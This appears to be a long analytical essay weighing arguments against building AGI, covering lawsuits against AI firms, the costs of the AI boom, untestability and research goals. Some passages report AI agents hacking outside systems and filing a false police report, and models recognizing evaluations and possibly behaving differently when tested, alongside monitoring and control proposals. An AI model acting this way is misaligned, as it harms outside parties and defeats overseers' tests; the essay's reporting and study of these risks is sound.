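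It is harder to say what crime this person committed. They did not intend to kill, so they probably did not commit attempted murder. American law usually defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and there was no risk here. An executive who is wrong about AGI would be in the same position. The argument is therefore more convincing as a moral criticism than as a ground for prosecution.

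The executives' usual defence is that somebody else would build AGI if they didn't, and would take less care. Suppose an executive believes the chance of disaster is 25% if the company stays in the race and 27% if it leaves. Staying would then reduce the danger, on the executive's own estimate. This is a real answer to the charge of recklessness, but the leaders of five companies can't all be right that their own company is the most careful. The defence also doesn't excuse an executive who refuses to stop when the others would stop too.

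A joint halt may also expose companies to antitrust claims. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) describes a September suit alleging that the four companies illegally coordinated a slowdown and thereby made subscriptions less valuable. But the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Executives who believe what they say about the danger can therefore ask for a law that binds everyone, and critics can fairly judge these executives by how hard they push for one.

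Another difficulty is that the executives may not mean what they say. Critics who dismiss talk of extinction as marketing can't also accuse the same executives of believing it and continuing their work anyway. They can say that the executives are either reckless or dishonest, and shouldn't be in charge of the project in either case. This is a good debating point, but it overlooks executives who sincerely think the danger is small, or who once thought it was large and have changed their minds.

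The argument also puts candid leaders at a disadvantage. Two companies might train identical models, one led by people who warn about the danger and the other by people who see none. By this argument, only the leaders who gave the warning would be acting wrongly, and they could avoid blame by convincing themselves that there was no danger. So the argument gives the public a reason to distrust particular executives and to want outsiders to supervise them, but a law against building AGI also has to apply to executives who see no danger.

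### The Public Citizen suit

On November 12, 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want a court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders. They also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, the legal term for harm to public health or to the public's enjoyment of its surroundings.

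Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) devotes much of its opening to the warnings. In 2015 Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, said that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". Elon Musk of SpaceX has spoken of "civilization destruction". Google DeepMind warned in a paper of harms that could "permanently destroy humanity" and considered it plausible that AGI would arrive by 2030. Two days before the suit was filed, Anthropic told American securities regulators that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover.

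Some of these statements are better evidence than others of what the companies' leaders believe today. Altman's is more than a decade old and sounds partly like a joke, since he added that "there will be great companies created" in the meantime. Mark Zuckerberg, whom the plaintiffs also quote, mentioned "safety concerns" but gave no probability. Anthropic's statement is recent and formal, though companies have legal reasons to mention every conceivable risk when they sell shares.

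Dario Amodei's statement is the most useful to the plaintiffs, because in 2025 he put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, adds that he also gave a 75% chance that it goes well, which the plaintiffs leave out when they quote him. That chance of a good outcome does not excuse him by itself, just as a surgeon may perform an operation that kills one patient in four only on patients who have agreed to it.

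After summarizing the executives' warnings, the plaintiffs write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," and add that science and independent experts support the warnings. The warnings wouldn't need to be true if they served only to show that the executives are acting badly by their own standards, but the plaintiffs also use them as evidence that the public is in danger, so they have to be true, or at least well founded. A court deciding whether to halt an industry will mostly want to know about the danger. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible can use the executives' words to blame them, but cannot agree with the plaintiffs that the executives are right about AGI.

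Other parts of the case require no belief that AGI is achievable. The plaintiffs list things AI agents have already done, including the break-in at Hugging Face, an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they call five practices unlawful, including developing AGI or superintelligence and deploying systems that hack other people's computers.

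The order the plaintiffs want does not depend on the word "AGI". According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), it would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best one on the day of the filing, and from letting AI systems conduct or direct research into more capable ones on their own. The complaint is about AGI, but critics who find that term meaningless can at least understand the activities the order would forbid. "More capable" still needs a definition. A new model might be better at mathematics than the old one and worse at biology, and the court would have to decide whether it counted as more capable.

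The order would bind all five defendants, so none could complain that the other four would carry on. But competitors elsewhere, including those in China, could continue. OpenAI has also shown that one company can stop for a time without its rivals. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, Claims Journal reports.

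Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of safety problems persuasive but doubts that the plaintiffs will get the court order they want, because proving that AI is risky does not prove that the law allows a court to suspend a whole field of technology. Hetzscholdt also thinks the plaintiffs confuse not fully understanding a system with being unable to control it. Nobody can predict with certainty how an aircraft or a drug will behave, but regulators permit both because people can test them and limit the risks.

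Four days after the nonprofits sued, California filed a narrower suit against OpenAI alone over the Hugging Face break-in. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI and alleges that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in a badly secured environment without proper oversight. This argument also relies on what the builders believed, but that belief was about the hacking skills of existing models, and the break-in showed it was true. Someone who thinks AGI is a fantasy could accept all these allegations. The allegations would justify penalties and stricter containment, but OpenAI could keep trying to build AGI in a properly secured laboratory.

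## Harms of pursuing AGI even if it never arrives

Someone who thinks that nobody can build AGI can still object to the damage that companies do while they try. The argument runs as follows:

1. Companies promise AGI, and investors and governments give them money partly because of the promise.
2. The companies spend the money on data centres, data and labour, at the expense of people who share a power grid with a data centre or label data for low pay.
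3. When people complain, the companies and their supporters answer that AGI will more than make up for it, so the problems go uncorrected.
4. Only a few firms can afford to take part. They gain power and keep it even if AGI never arrives.

None of these steps requires AGI to be possible, and the argument is stronger if it isn't. A person who expects AGI to cure most diseases might accept a lot of damage along the way, but someone who expects no AGI has much less reason to accept it.

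The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, makes this argument at length. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments" because supporters describe a machine so powerful that building it seems worth any sacrifice. People who proposed a technical fix for a social problem used to have to explain how it would work, but someone who says that AGI will solve climate change can skip the explanation because the AGI is supposed to find the solution.

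### The money

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined forecasts for the full year at $720 billion to $740 billion. Five technology companies now invest more than the world invests in producing oil and natural gas, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

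It is harder to show that the promise of AGI attracts this money. In June 2026, around the time OpenAI announced that it had filed confidentially to go public, Sam Altman published three goals for the company, including giving "everyone on Earth a personal AGI", Fortune (2026) reports. OpenAI does need investors who believe in its future. In 2025 it took in $13 billion and spent $34 billion, according to figures from the journalist Ed Zitron that Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* repeats.

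But those investors may be counting on ordinary growth. The IEA notes that the main providers of AI models reported three times as many active users and five times as much revenue over the past year. It also writes that the boom now costs more than companies can pay for themselves, so the pace of building depends on the returns that financial markets expect. Those returns could come from selling chatbots to offices. There is good evidence that investors' expectations attract the money, but it is an inference that AGI is a large part of what they expect.

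In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent $1 billion on a similar promise. Its Strategic Computing Initiative was meant to produce general advances in AI and keep the United States ahead of Japan, but the AI Now Institute calls it a failure even by its own goals. The four big firms now spend roughly that much in half a day, before adjusting for inflation.

Spending on AGI isn't a harm in itself. Investors chose to take the risk, and if AGI never arrives, companies can use the data centres for something else, though the chips will soon be out of date. The harm would fall on people who had no choice, such as workers who lost their jobs in a crash, or on whoever would otherwise have had the money. These losses are also inferred, because the crash has not happened and nobody knows what investors would have paid for instead.

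### Electricity

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. World consumption that year was 28,600 TWh, according to IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), so data centres used about 1.7% of the total. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that their demand grew by 17% that year, while total electricity demand grew by 3%. On those figures, data centres accounted for about a twelfth of the increase in world demand. The IEA expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of the total.

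The burden is much heavier in some places than in others. In the United States, data centres made up around half of the growth in electricity demand in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. Whether this raises other people's bills depends on the local grid. A large new customer can lower prices where power stations stand idle, because it shares the fixed costs, but prices may rise where supply is tight and somebody has to pay for new power stations and lines.

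The consumption is well documented, but any rise in bills has to be shown separately for each place. The effect on the climate is real but fairly small. The IEA projects that emissions from data centres will double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, roughly 2% of all emissions from electricity. All these figures cover every kind of data centre, including those that stream films and store company records. Data centres that specialise in AI are growing fastest, and their consumption rose 50% in 2025.

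### Data workers

Data workers label images, rate chatbots' answers and remove violent or sexual material. Germany's development agency, GIZ (2026), reports that AI companies rely on millions of them, disproportionately in poorer countries. The evidence of harm is more direct here than for any other part of the argument, because researchers can ask the workers themselves.

Wilson, Mair and colleagues questioned 134 data workers in Kenya for *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). The workers described low pay and a lack of compensation for having to look at graphic material. Conditions can be poor in rich countries too. In 2025, AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 American data workers for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The median wage was $15 an hour, and a quarter of the workers relied on public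 assistance. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time.

The organizers advertised the American survey on social media and through workers' networks, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) describes a far better-paid group of 45 American moderators, labellers and technology support workers, more than half of whom earned $90,000 a year or more. Neither sample is good evidence of what is typical.

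Some of the damage is psychological. *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 134 content moderators in Africa, most of whom had worked on Meta's or TikTok's platforms. Of these, 55% had moderate-to-severe or severe psychological distress, and the group's distress was worse than that reported by moderators in other regions. Former moderators fared worse than current ones. The researchers take this as a sign of lasting trauma, though the people who suffered most may have been the ones who left. Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025) gives accounts of trauma and drug dependency from interviews with 113 moderators and data labellers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines.

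Much of this work was for social media and would exist even if no one were pursuing AGI. But the same people sometimes also label data for AI companies. Sama, a contractor in Kenya that moderated Facebook, later had workers label descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI to help make ChatGPT safer.

Workers also find it hard to hold anyone responsible. Silva counts at least 30 contractors that supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*. When workers have sued, Google and Meta have denied being their employers and pointed to the contractors. Yet a contractor may depend on a single client for up to 48% of its revenue. Americans who worked on Google's AI for the contractor Appen won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. A year later Google ended the contract, which had provided about 30%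 of Appen's revenue. Google said it wanted to be more efficient, and Silva does not show that the raise was the reason. Appen says it has since introduced rates that give everyone at least the local minimum wage.

### The promise as an excuse

The AI Now Institute argues that talk of AGI gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing AI systems are already affecting people. The clearest example is Eric Schmidt's dismissal of worries about emissions. The institute thinks the same reasoning could be used to end public funding for science, since AGI would soon make the discoveries anyway. Companies can also dismiss the failings of today's chatbots because AGI is supposed to be entirely new.

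The institute adds that people lose their say over AI in their own work. Nurses have fought to influence how hospitals use it, and parents have opposed facial recognition in classrooms. Such fights get harder when executives describe a transformation of everyone's lives as inevitable. In the paper that DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces, Gebru and Torres accuse the movement to build AGI of using the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability.

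Influential people do say these things, but the claim that governments would otherwise have acted is an inference. Politicians who want light regulation also talk about jobs, growth and competition with China. Some governments have acted during the boom, too. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, voted 406 to 8 to adopt the first global treaty with binding standards for gig work. The treaty covers online data labelling and content moderation as well as taxi driving and deliveries. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) calls it a major step towards protecting millions of workers. California sued OpenAI in November.

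### Power in a few firms

Companies improved their models largely by adding data and computing power. The AI Now Institute argues that this approach strengthened the few firms that already controlled both, and that pursuing AGI keeps them spending on it.

Close to half of the $34 billion OpenAI spent in 2025 went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power, according to Cape Fear Advisors. A newcomer can still overtake the leader. Parekh (2026), in the article *AI*, compares Anthropic to a Pepsi that has become the Coke, at least for now. But Anthropic has committed to buying about $800 billion of computing power, which very few companies are large enough to supply. Power is also concentrated inside the firms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to largely control Anthropic indefinitely through a special class of share.

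A few firms do most of the spending on AI, and they would keep their data centres, customers and contracts even if AGI turned out to be impossible. It is less clear how much the pursuit of AGI has contributed to this concentration of power, because the same firms dominated search, online shopping and cloud computing before they began to talk about AGI.

### If the companies gave up on AGI

One way to test the argument is to imagine that the same firms gave up on AGI and built profitable general chatbots instead. Dropping only the word "AGI" would change very little, since a firm can keep the aim under another name, such as Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter". To make a difference, the firms would have to drop the aim itself and whatever they do only for its sake.

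Anthropic shows how hard it is to separate spending on AGI from spending on existing AI products. It already has a profitable business, with a cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. But Mowshowitz describes its core plan as "closing the loop", or having AI build better AI, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. Without that plan, it would still need data centres for its existing customers, but it is unclear how much of the $800 billion it would still spend.

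OpenAI's losses give a rough idea of how much spending might disappear without hopes of AGI. To break even in 2025, the company would have had to cut its costs by about 60%, assuming its revenue held up. But ordinary start-ups also often lose money for years, so the share of spending that depended on hopes of AGI was presumably smaller.

How much electricity chatbots use depends on the task. Replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use now, according to the IEA. Making videos or running AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request, and companies would want to sell those services whether or not they believed in AGI. Training uses less electricity than people might expect. Wilson and colleagues cite a figure of 21.5 gigawatt-hours for training Llama 3.1, a large model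 that Meta released in 2024. Data centres used over 20,000 times as much in 2025. However, newer models take far more energy to train, and the figure excludes data preparation.

Data workers would gain least if companies stopped pursuing AGI. Wilson and colleagues think that ambitions such as AGI intensify the demand for data, and that companies increasingly create data just to make models bigger. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the demand comes from AGI. In one of the worst cases in Silva's article, which did not involve AGI, workers in the Philippines who labelled data for Google's self-driving cars told reporters they earned less than the legal minimum wage. A self-driving car is a well-scoped system, meaning one built for a stated task and setting so that engineers can test it against that task, but its makers still have an incentive to buy cheap labour.

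| Harm | Evidence | If firms gave up on AGI | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money lost or diverted | Spending shown, losses inferred | Smaller, by an unknown amount | The AGI goal and scale |
| Electricity use and emissions | Use shown, higher bills vary by place | Most would remain | Scale |
| Low pay and trauma among data workers | Shown, in samples that may not be typical | Nearly all would remain | Any commercial AI |
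| Delay in regulating present systems | Excuses shown, effect on laws inferred | Smaller, unless firms found another excuse | The AGI goal |
| Power in a few firms | Concentration shown, role of AGI inferred | Most would remain | Scale |

The harms with the best evidence are thus those that depend least on AGI. A critic could reply that scale and the AGI goal are not separate, because companies would never have built on this scale without hoping for AGI. That may be true of how the boom began, since OpenAI was aiming at AGI years before it had a popular product. But now that more than a billion people use AI, a company could justify a very large data centre without mentioning AGI.

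### Benefits of the attempt

The attempt to build AGI has also done some good, which should be weighed against the harms. In 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, as Alexander mentions in his letter to Pinker, and Anthropic's Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) report a survey of 637 American and British scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Google helped run the survey, and saving time is not the same as making discoveries. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

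Critics reply that some of the most celebrated gains came from specialised systems. Google DeepMind's hurricane model, which did not require AGI, makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Wilson and colleagues contrast systems that predict floods and the shapes of proteins with data that companies collect only to enlarge their models. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI, many of them improvements to particular industrial processes, could save 3% of the world's final energy consumption by 2035.

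This reply works for hurricane forecasting but not for mathematics, because the models that produced the 2026 proofs were general and nobody had built a specialised system that could do the same. Even the hurricane example is awkward for the critics, because Google DeepMind, which made the model, has pursued AGI since its founding. Its wider ambitions may have attracted researchers who then worked on the weather.

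The same test should apply to the benefits as to the harms. If low pay for data workers doesn't count against AGI because any commercial AI would involve it, then the hours that scientists save with a chatbot don't count in its favour either. The mathematical results are the benefit most likely to depend on the race for more capable models, and losing them would be a real drawback of limiting it. But they don't help a moderator in Nairobi, and a large benefit to one person doesn't excuse harming another when the company could have paid for the harm. Paying data workers properly would not have prevented the mathematical results.

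### Remedies

Each of these harms has a fairly direct remedy, and most can be stated without reference to AGI. To protect data workers, governments could ratify the new labour treaty, which binds only the countries that ratify it. It requires them to ensure that companies don't misclassify employees as contractors. Human Rights Watch explains that some protections, including safe working conditions and the right to bargain collectively, apply whatever a worker's status. Silva also wants technology firms to disclose which contractors they use, and regulators to consider workers when they review deals such as Meta's purchase of 49% of the data-labelling company Scale AI. Stopping AI development would also end the harm to data workers, but they would lose their jobs. Many of the American workers in the 2025 survey valued being able to work from home, and a third of them had a disability.

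The IEA suggests charging data centres a fair share of the cost of new power lines and connecting them sooner if they agree to use less electricity at busy times. A government could go further and refuse permits where the grid can't meet the extra demand. That would limit building without officials having to decide whether a data centre was for AGI.

Limits on spending are harder to justify, because people are normally free to waste their own money. There is a better case for limiting how much banks and pension funds can risk, and for requiring companies to define AGI when they promise it to investors. If a company had to say what it was promising and by when, investors could sue it for misleading them.

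Strict liability and limits on deployment would address the excuse most directly. Under strict liability, a company pays for the damage its product does even if nobody can prove carelessness. OpenAI would owe Hugging Face compensation for the July break-in and could not defend itself by promising a future cure for cancer. A regulator could also keep a system out of hospitals until its makers had shown that it worked there, however promising the next system might be.

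A ban on superintelligence would do little about these harms. A company could promise never to build one and go on running the same data centres, paying the same contractors and selling the same chatbots. The remedies above, meanwhile, would not stop companies from trying to build AGI, since a rich company could pay its data workers well, cover the cost of its electricity, compensate anyone it injured and carry on. Critics who would still want such a company to stop need a reason other than these harms.

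## Reasons to reject AGI as a goal even if it can be built

Some critics would reject AGI even if companies could pursue it without harming anyone. They argue that nobody could show that AGI is safe, that researchers have better goals, and that most people never asked for a machine that could replace them. Someone can accept these arguments whether or not they think AGI is possible.

### The untestability argument

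Timnit Gebru once worked as a circuit designer, and she told The Markup that this experience led to her paper on documenting the data used in AI. An engineer who buys an electronic component gets a datasheet that lists the conditions in which it works. In their 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can test AGI as engineers test ordinary products. Set out in steps, the argument is:

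1. To show that a system is safe, engineers have to say what it is for and where it will operate, and then test it under those conditions.
2. AGI is supposed to do any task in any environment, so nobody can say what it is for or where it will operate.
3. Nobody can therefore show that AGI is safe.
4. If a system could do serious damage, nobody should build it without being able to show that it is safe.
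5. So nobody should build AGI.

Gebru seems to accept the moral premise as well as the technical ones. The Stanford Daily's *Utopia for Whom?* quotes her calling the attempt to build AGI "an inherently unsafe practice". She prefers well-scoped systems.

A program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina is a system of this kind. Its makers can specify which cameras it works with, which patients it is for and what it should report. They can then test it on 3,000 patients whose condition doctors already know. If it makes no dangerous mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that its rate of such mistakes is below 1 in 1,000, because a program with that rate would have only about a 5% chance of passing (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

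This calculation works only if the test patients resemble the patients who will use the program later. The makers of a general assistant can't choose a representative sample. One customer may ask it about chest pain while another lets it run a company's servers, and three thousand perfect medical answers are no evidence that it won't damage the servers. Next year people will also use it for things that nobody has thought of yet.

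Some people who worry about AGI because they expect it to arrive share this premise. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, a post on an AI safety forum, describes an engineering firm where everyone knew how often a subsystem had to report a measurement and how much error was acceptable. The post then imagines an "AGI Jeff Bezos". Nobody knows what such a system should be doing at any given moment, and the post argues that this is the point of building one. A machine that could invent new businesses would be much less useful if somebody had to specify them first.

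Gebru and Torres's example is Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised as able to summarize academic papers, solve mathematical problems and more. Globaia recounts that Meta withdrew the public demo after three days, when users had produced authoritative-sounding nonsense with it on subjects from crushed glass to antisemitism. This is weak evidence that nobody can test a general system, because if the public could find the faults in three days, Meta's testers could have found them before the launch.

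### Whether the argument proves too much

Gebru and Torres also apply the argument to existing systems, which they call "unscoped and thus unsafe". That makes it useful to people who think AGI is impossible, since companies can build unscoped systems without building AGI. But it also counts against every general-purpose chatbot on sale. Anyone who finds those chatbots acceptable has to reject one of the premises or explain why the chatbots can't do serious damage.

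Employers also rely on general abilities that nobody has fully tested when they hire an assistant, and they can't list everything that person will do. They accept this because they have long experience of human beings, one assistant can do only so much damage, and courts can punish a dishonest one. These reasons don't carry over easily to a new AI model. Thousands of copies may have the same fault and act on it at the same time.

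Computer processors are general too, since they can run any program, but they have an exact specification. A processor has to carry out each instruction correctly, and its manufacturer can check this without knowing what programs people will write. The developer of a language model can likewise check that the computer multiplies the model's numbers correctly, but this doesn't help predict whether the model will give dangerous advice.

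The argument's strength also depends on the definition of AGI. It works best against a "universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment", which Globaia attributes to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. It works less well against the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which lists ten abilities and a way to test each. However, those tests measure only what a machine can do, so a machine could pass all of them and still act harmfully, for example by breaking into a hospital's computers when someone asked it to fetch a file.

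### How developers test general models

Developers do test general models at length. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) devotes more than 60 pages to the danger that its models might act against the company's intentions in high-stakes settings. It divides the case for safety into claims and gives reasons for each. One claim is that severe and widespread hidden misalignment is very unlikely.

Governments also run tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute placed four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company to find out whether they would sabotage safety research. This is a sensible way to deal with the lack of a specification, because testers can't cover every task but can choose the ones where a failure would do the most damage.

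Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes that developers train the model to follow human intentions, and also restrict what it can reach and monitor what it does, so that it could do little harm even if it behaved badly. Together these measures could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. If this worked, the first premise of Gebru and Torres's argument would be false, because developers could keep the model from doing harm without knowing how it would behave outside those controls.

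### Models that recognize tests

Models have learned to notice when people are testing them, which weakens these methods. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests AI models for deception, warns that a model capable of deceiving people could behave well when it recognized a test and differently once customers were using it.

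The 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 does this. That also depends on how often the model suspects a test during real work. If it suspected one in 90% of real jobs, its suspicion would hardly help it tell tests from real work. If it did so in only 5% of them, it could behave well in nearly every test and badly in nearly every job. Souly and colleagues studied both this ability to distinguish tests from real use and the tendency to sabotage.

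There is some evidence that this suspicion affects what models do. When Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during its own tests, the model's awareness of being tested appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of them, compared with 32% for an earlier model, Opus 5. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. Without one, nobody outside the company can tell whether, or by how much, the tests make the model look safer than it is.

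Testing has already failed in practice. After Claude models broke into outside organizations' systems in 2026, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution, but says the most worrying behaviour is still difficult to find before release. The AI Security Institute also reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, which makes DeepMind's second line of defence less reliable.

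This evidence supports Gebru and Torres's conclusion, but for a different reason. They object that AGI has no specification, whereas a model that recognizes tests would be hard to assess even if everyone agreed what it was for. A well-scoped system can have the same problem. For example, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Regulators needed to test cars on the road to deal with this, but they did not need a new theory of engineering.

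So general systems are hard to test because they have no specification, and the results are hard to trust because the systems can recognize tests. Researchers may find ways around both problems. Apollo wants outside testers to have access to a model's internal workings, where they could look for signs that it has identified a likely test, even when its output doesn't show this. Until such methods work, nobody can show that the most capable general systems are safe, though someone may eventually be able to.

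Part of the safety camp had reached a similar view by 2024, when Cohen, Kolt and Bengio wrote in *Science* that governments should prepare for AI systems that nobody can safely test. A test can itself do damage, as one did at Hugging Face.

### Six traps in choosing a goal

A goal can be a bad one even if pursuing it is perfectly safe. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six "traps", or common mistakes in deciding what to work on, and argue that talk of AGI makes each of them worse:

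- Illusion of consensus: people share a term and wrongly assume that they share a goal. Margaret Mitchell, one of the co-authors, told Tech Policy Press that she wondered what people thought Masayoshi Son meant when he promised President Trump AGI.
- Supercharging bad science: vague concepts allow researchers to claim more than their experiments show. For example, researchers have treated a model's ability to link objects with a wider visual context as evidence of "imagination", without considering whether it matches the human ability.
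- Presuming value-neutrality: researchers present a choice about what matters as a purely technical question. Proposals to measure "universal intelligence" do this if they don't examine why some abilities should count and others shouldn't.
- Goal lottery: money or luck decides what researchers pursue. They compete for the top score on popular tests because it brings them funding and prestige, although such scores are a poor guide to how well a model works in use.
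- Generality debt: developers rely on a flexible tool to put off decisions about what it should do. Mitchell says they train a model on newspapers, fan fiction and pictures of cats, then call it general without working out what it has learned.
- Normalized exclusion: researchers leave out people and disciplines that could improve the goal. The artist Eryk Salvaggio, another co-author, took part in an event where people tried to make language models misbehave, and found that the set-up made no sense for the way artists approach such systems.

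It is unclear how much the goal of AGI adds to these problems. Blili-Hamelin told Tech Policy Press that every problem in the section on bad science exists independently of AGI. He and his colleagues argue that the vague goal makes them worse, but they don't measure how much. A laboratory that stopped mentioning AGI could still chase test scores and ignore artists.

Their case for pursuing many goals is more convincing. Globaia describes a start-up called Lesan AI that translates Ethiopian languages. Its chief technology officer said investors walked away because they believed OpenAI and Meta had made the company obsolete, even though the big companies' models perform poorly in those languages. If everyone aims at one machine that does everything, people may neglect a modest product that already does one thing well.

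The history of the field is also a reason to pursue a variety of approaches. Researchers neglected deep learning, the method behind today's models, for decades while industry invested in expert systems, programs that follow hand-written rules. Researchers in a more open field might have discovered the mistake sooner. But spreading resources more evenly, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest, might have delayed the mathematical results of 2026.

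Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also consider whether researchers could keep AGI as a goal and define it better. They admit they can't rule this out, but think it would miss the point. People often like AGI as a goal because it unites the field behind a single vision, which is what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want to avoid. They add that words such as "intelligence" and "general" raise such high expectations that even a careful definition would encourage hype.

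If researchers do want a shared goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". This is vaguer than most definitions of AGI, and OpenAI could adopt it without changing anything, because it already says that its AGI will benefit humanity. Their partial answer is that the public should help decide what counts as a benefit, which leaves the difficult decisions to whatever procedure the public uses.

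They don't ask for a law against AGI. Blili-Hamelin said they had written for researchers and that a paper for policymakers would be different. He also said he had found many accounts of AGI "incredibly thoughtful". When asked, Mitchell advised policymakers to decide what AI should be useful for and what its makers need to demonstrate in each case.

### Who chose the goal

Salvaggio told Tech Policy Press that policymakers should treat AGI as a political proposal and ask whether they would accept it without the technology. OpenAI's definition of AGI, for example, describes a society in which machines do most paid work better than people. A politician who proposed such a society would have to explain what people would do in it.

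A small number of people made AGI the aim of an industry, without the approval of any electorate. Globaia reports that DeepMind started in 2010 with money from Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and others, and that Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others pledged $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015. The AI Now Institute points to the commercial logic of OpenAI's later agreement with Microsoft, which defined AGI by profit.

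But nobody voted for the internet or the mobile phone either. Most new technology comes from people who didn't ask permission, and governments regulate it afterwards if they need to. Critics can reply that AGI is different because its builders expect it to transform everyone's life, perhaps irreversibly. This is a good reason to give the public a say before anyone builds AGI, but not yet a reason to reject it, because the public might say yes.

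Salvaggio also worries that people might use AGI to settle questions they should argue about. He compares democracy to a student's essay, which a teacher assigns to make the student think. A better essay written by a machine would not serve that purpose. Salvaggio thinks that the process of disagreeing and deciding is likewise what democracy produces. On this view, even if a machine gave a country excellent policies, its citizens would lose that process.

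The objection applies to decisions that people value making for themselves, and many aren't like that. A patient with a rare disease mostly wants the right diagnosis. Even in politics, voters might welcome a machine that could predict which of two policies would reduce poverty more, as long as they still decided which policy to adopt. Salvaggio's argument therefore supports rules about who makes the final decision. It would support a ban on AGI only if people couldn't keep making those decisions once AGI existed.

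### The replacement of human work

The physicist Anthony Aguirre's main objection to AGI in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) is that it would replace people. Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. He thinks companies want AGI because automating human labour would let them take a large share of the world's $100 trillion annual economic output. Gebru makes a related complaint in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, accusing AI companies of trying to devalue and displace workers and to automate artists out of their jobs.

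If people lost their jobs, a government could replace their income by taxing the companies, but their bargaining power would be harder to replace. Workers can strike because employers need them, and governments depend on people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials. If machines could do all of this, the people who owned the machines would have less reason to listen to anyone else. Aguirre says this concentration of power would remain a danger even if somebody solved alignment.

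This argument depends more on whether AGI is feasible than the others do. Someone can believe that AGI would be bad for workers and also that it will never arrive, but then they have no such harm to prevent. The ordinary chatbots and agents that companies sell might still replace many workers. That would be a reason to regulate those products or strengthen labour law, whatever long-term aim their makers state.

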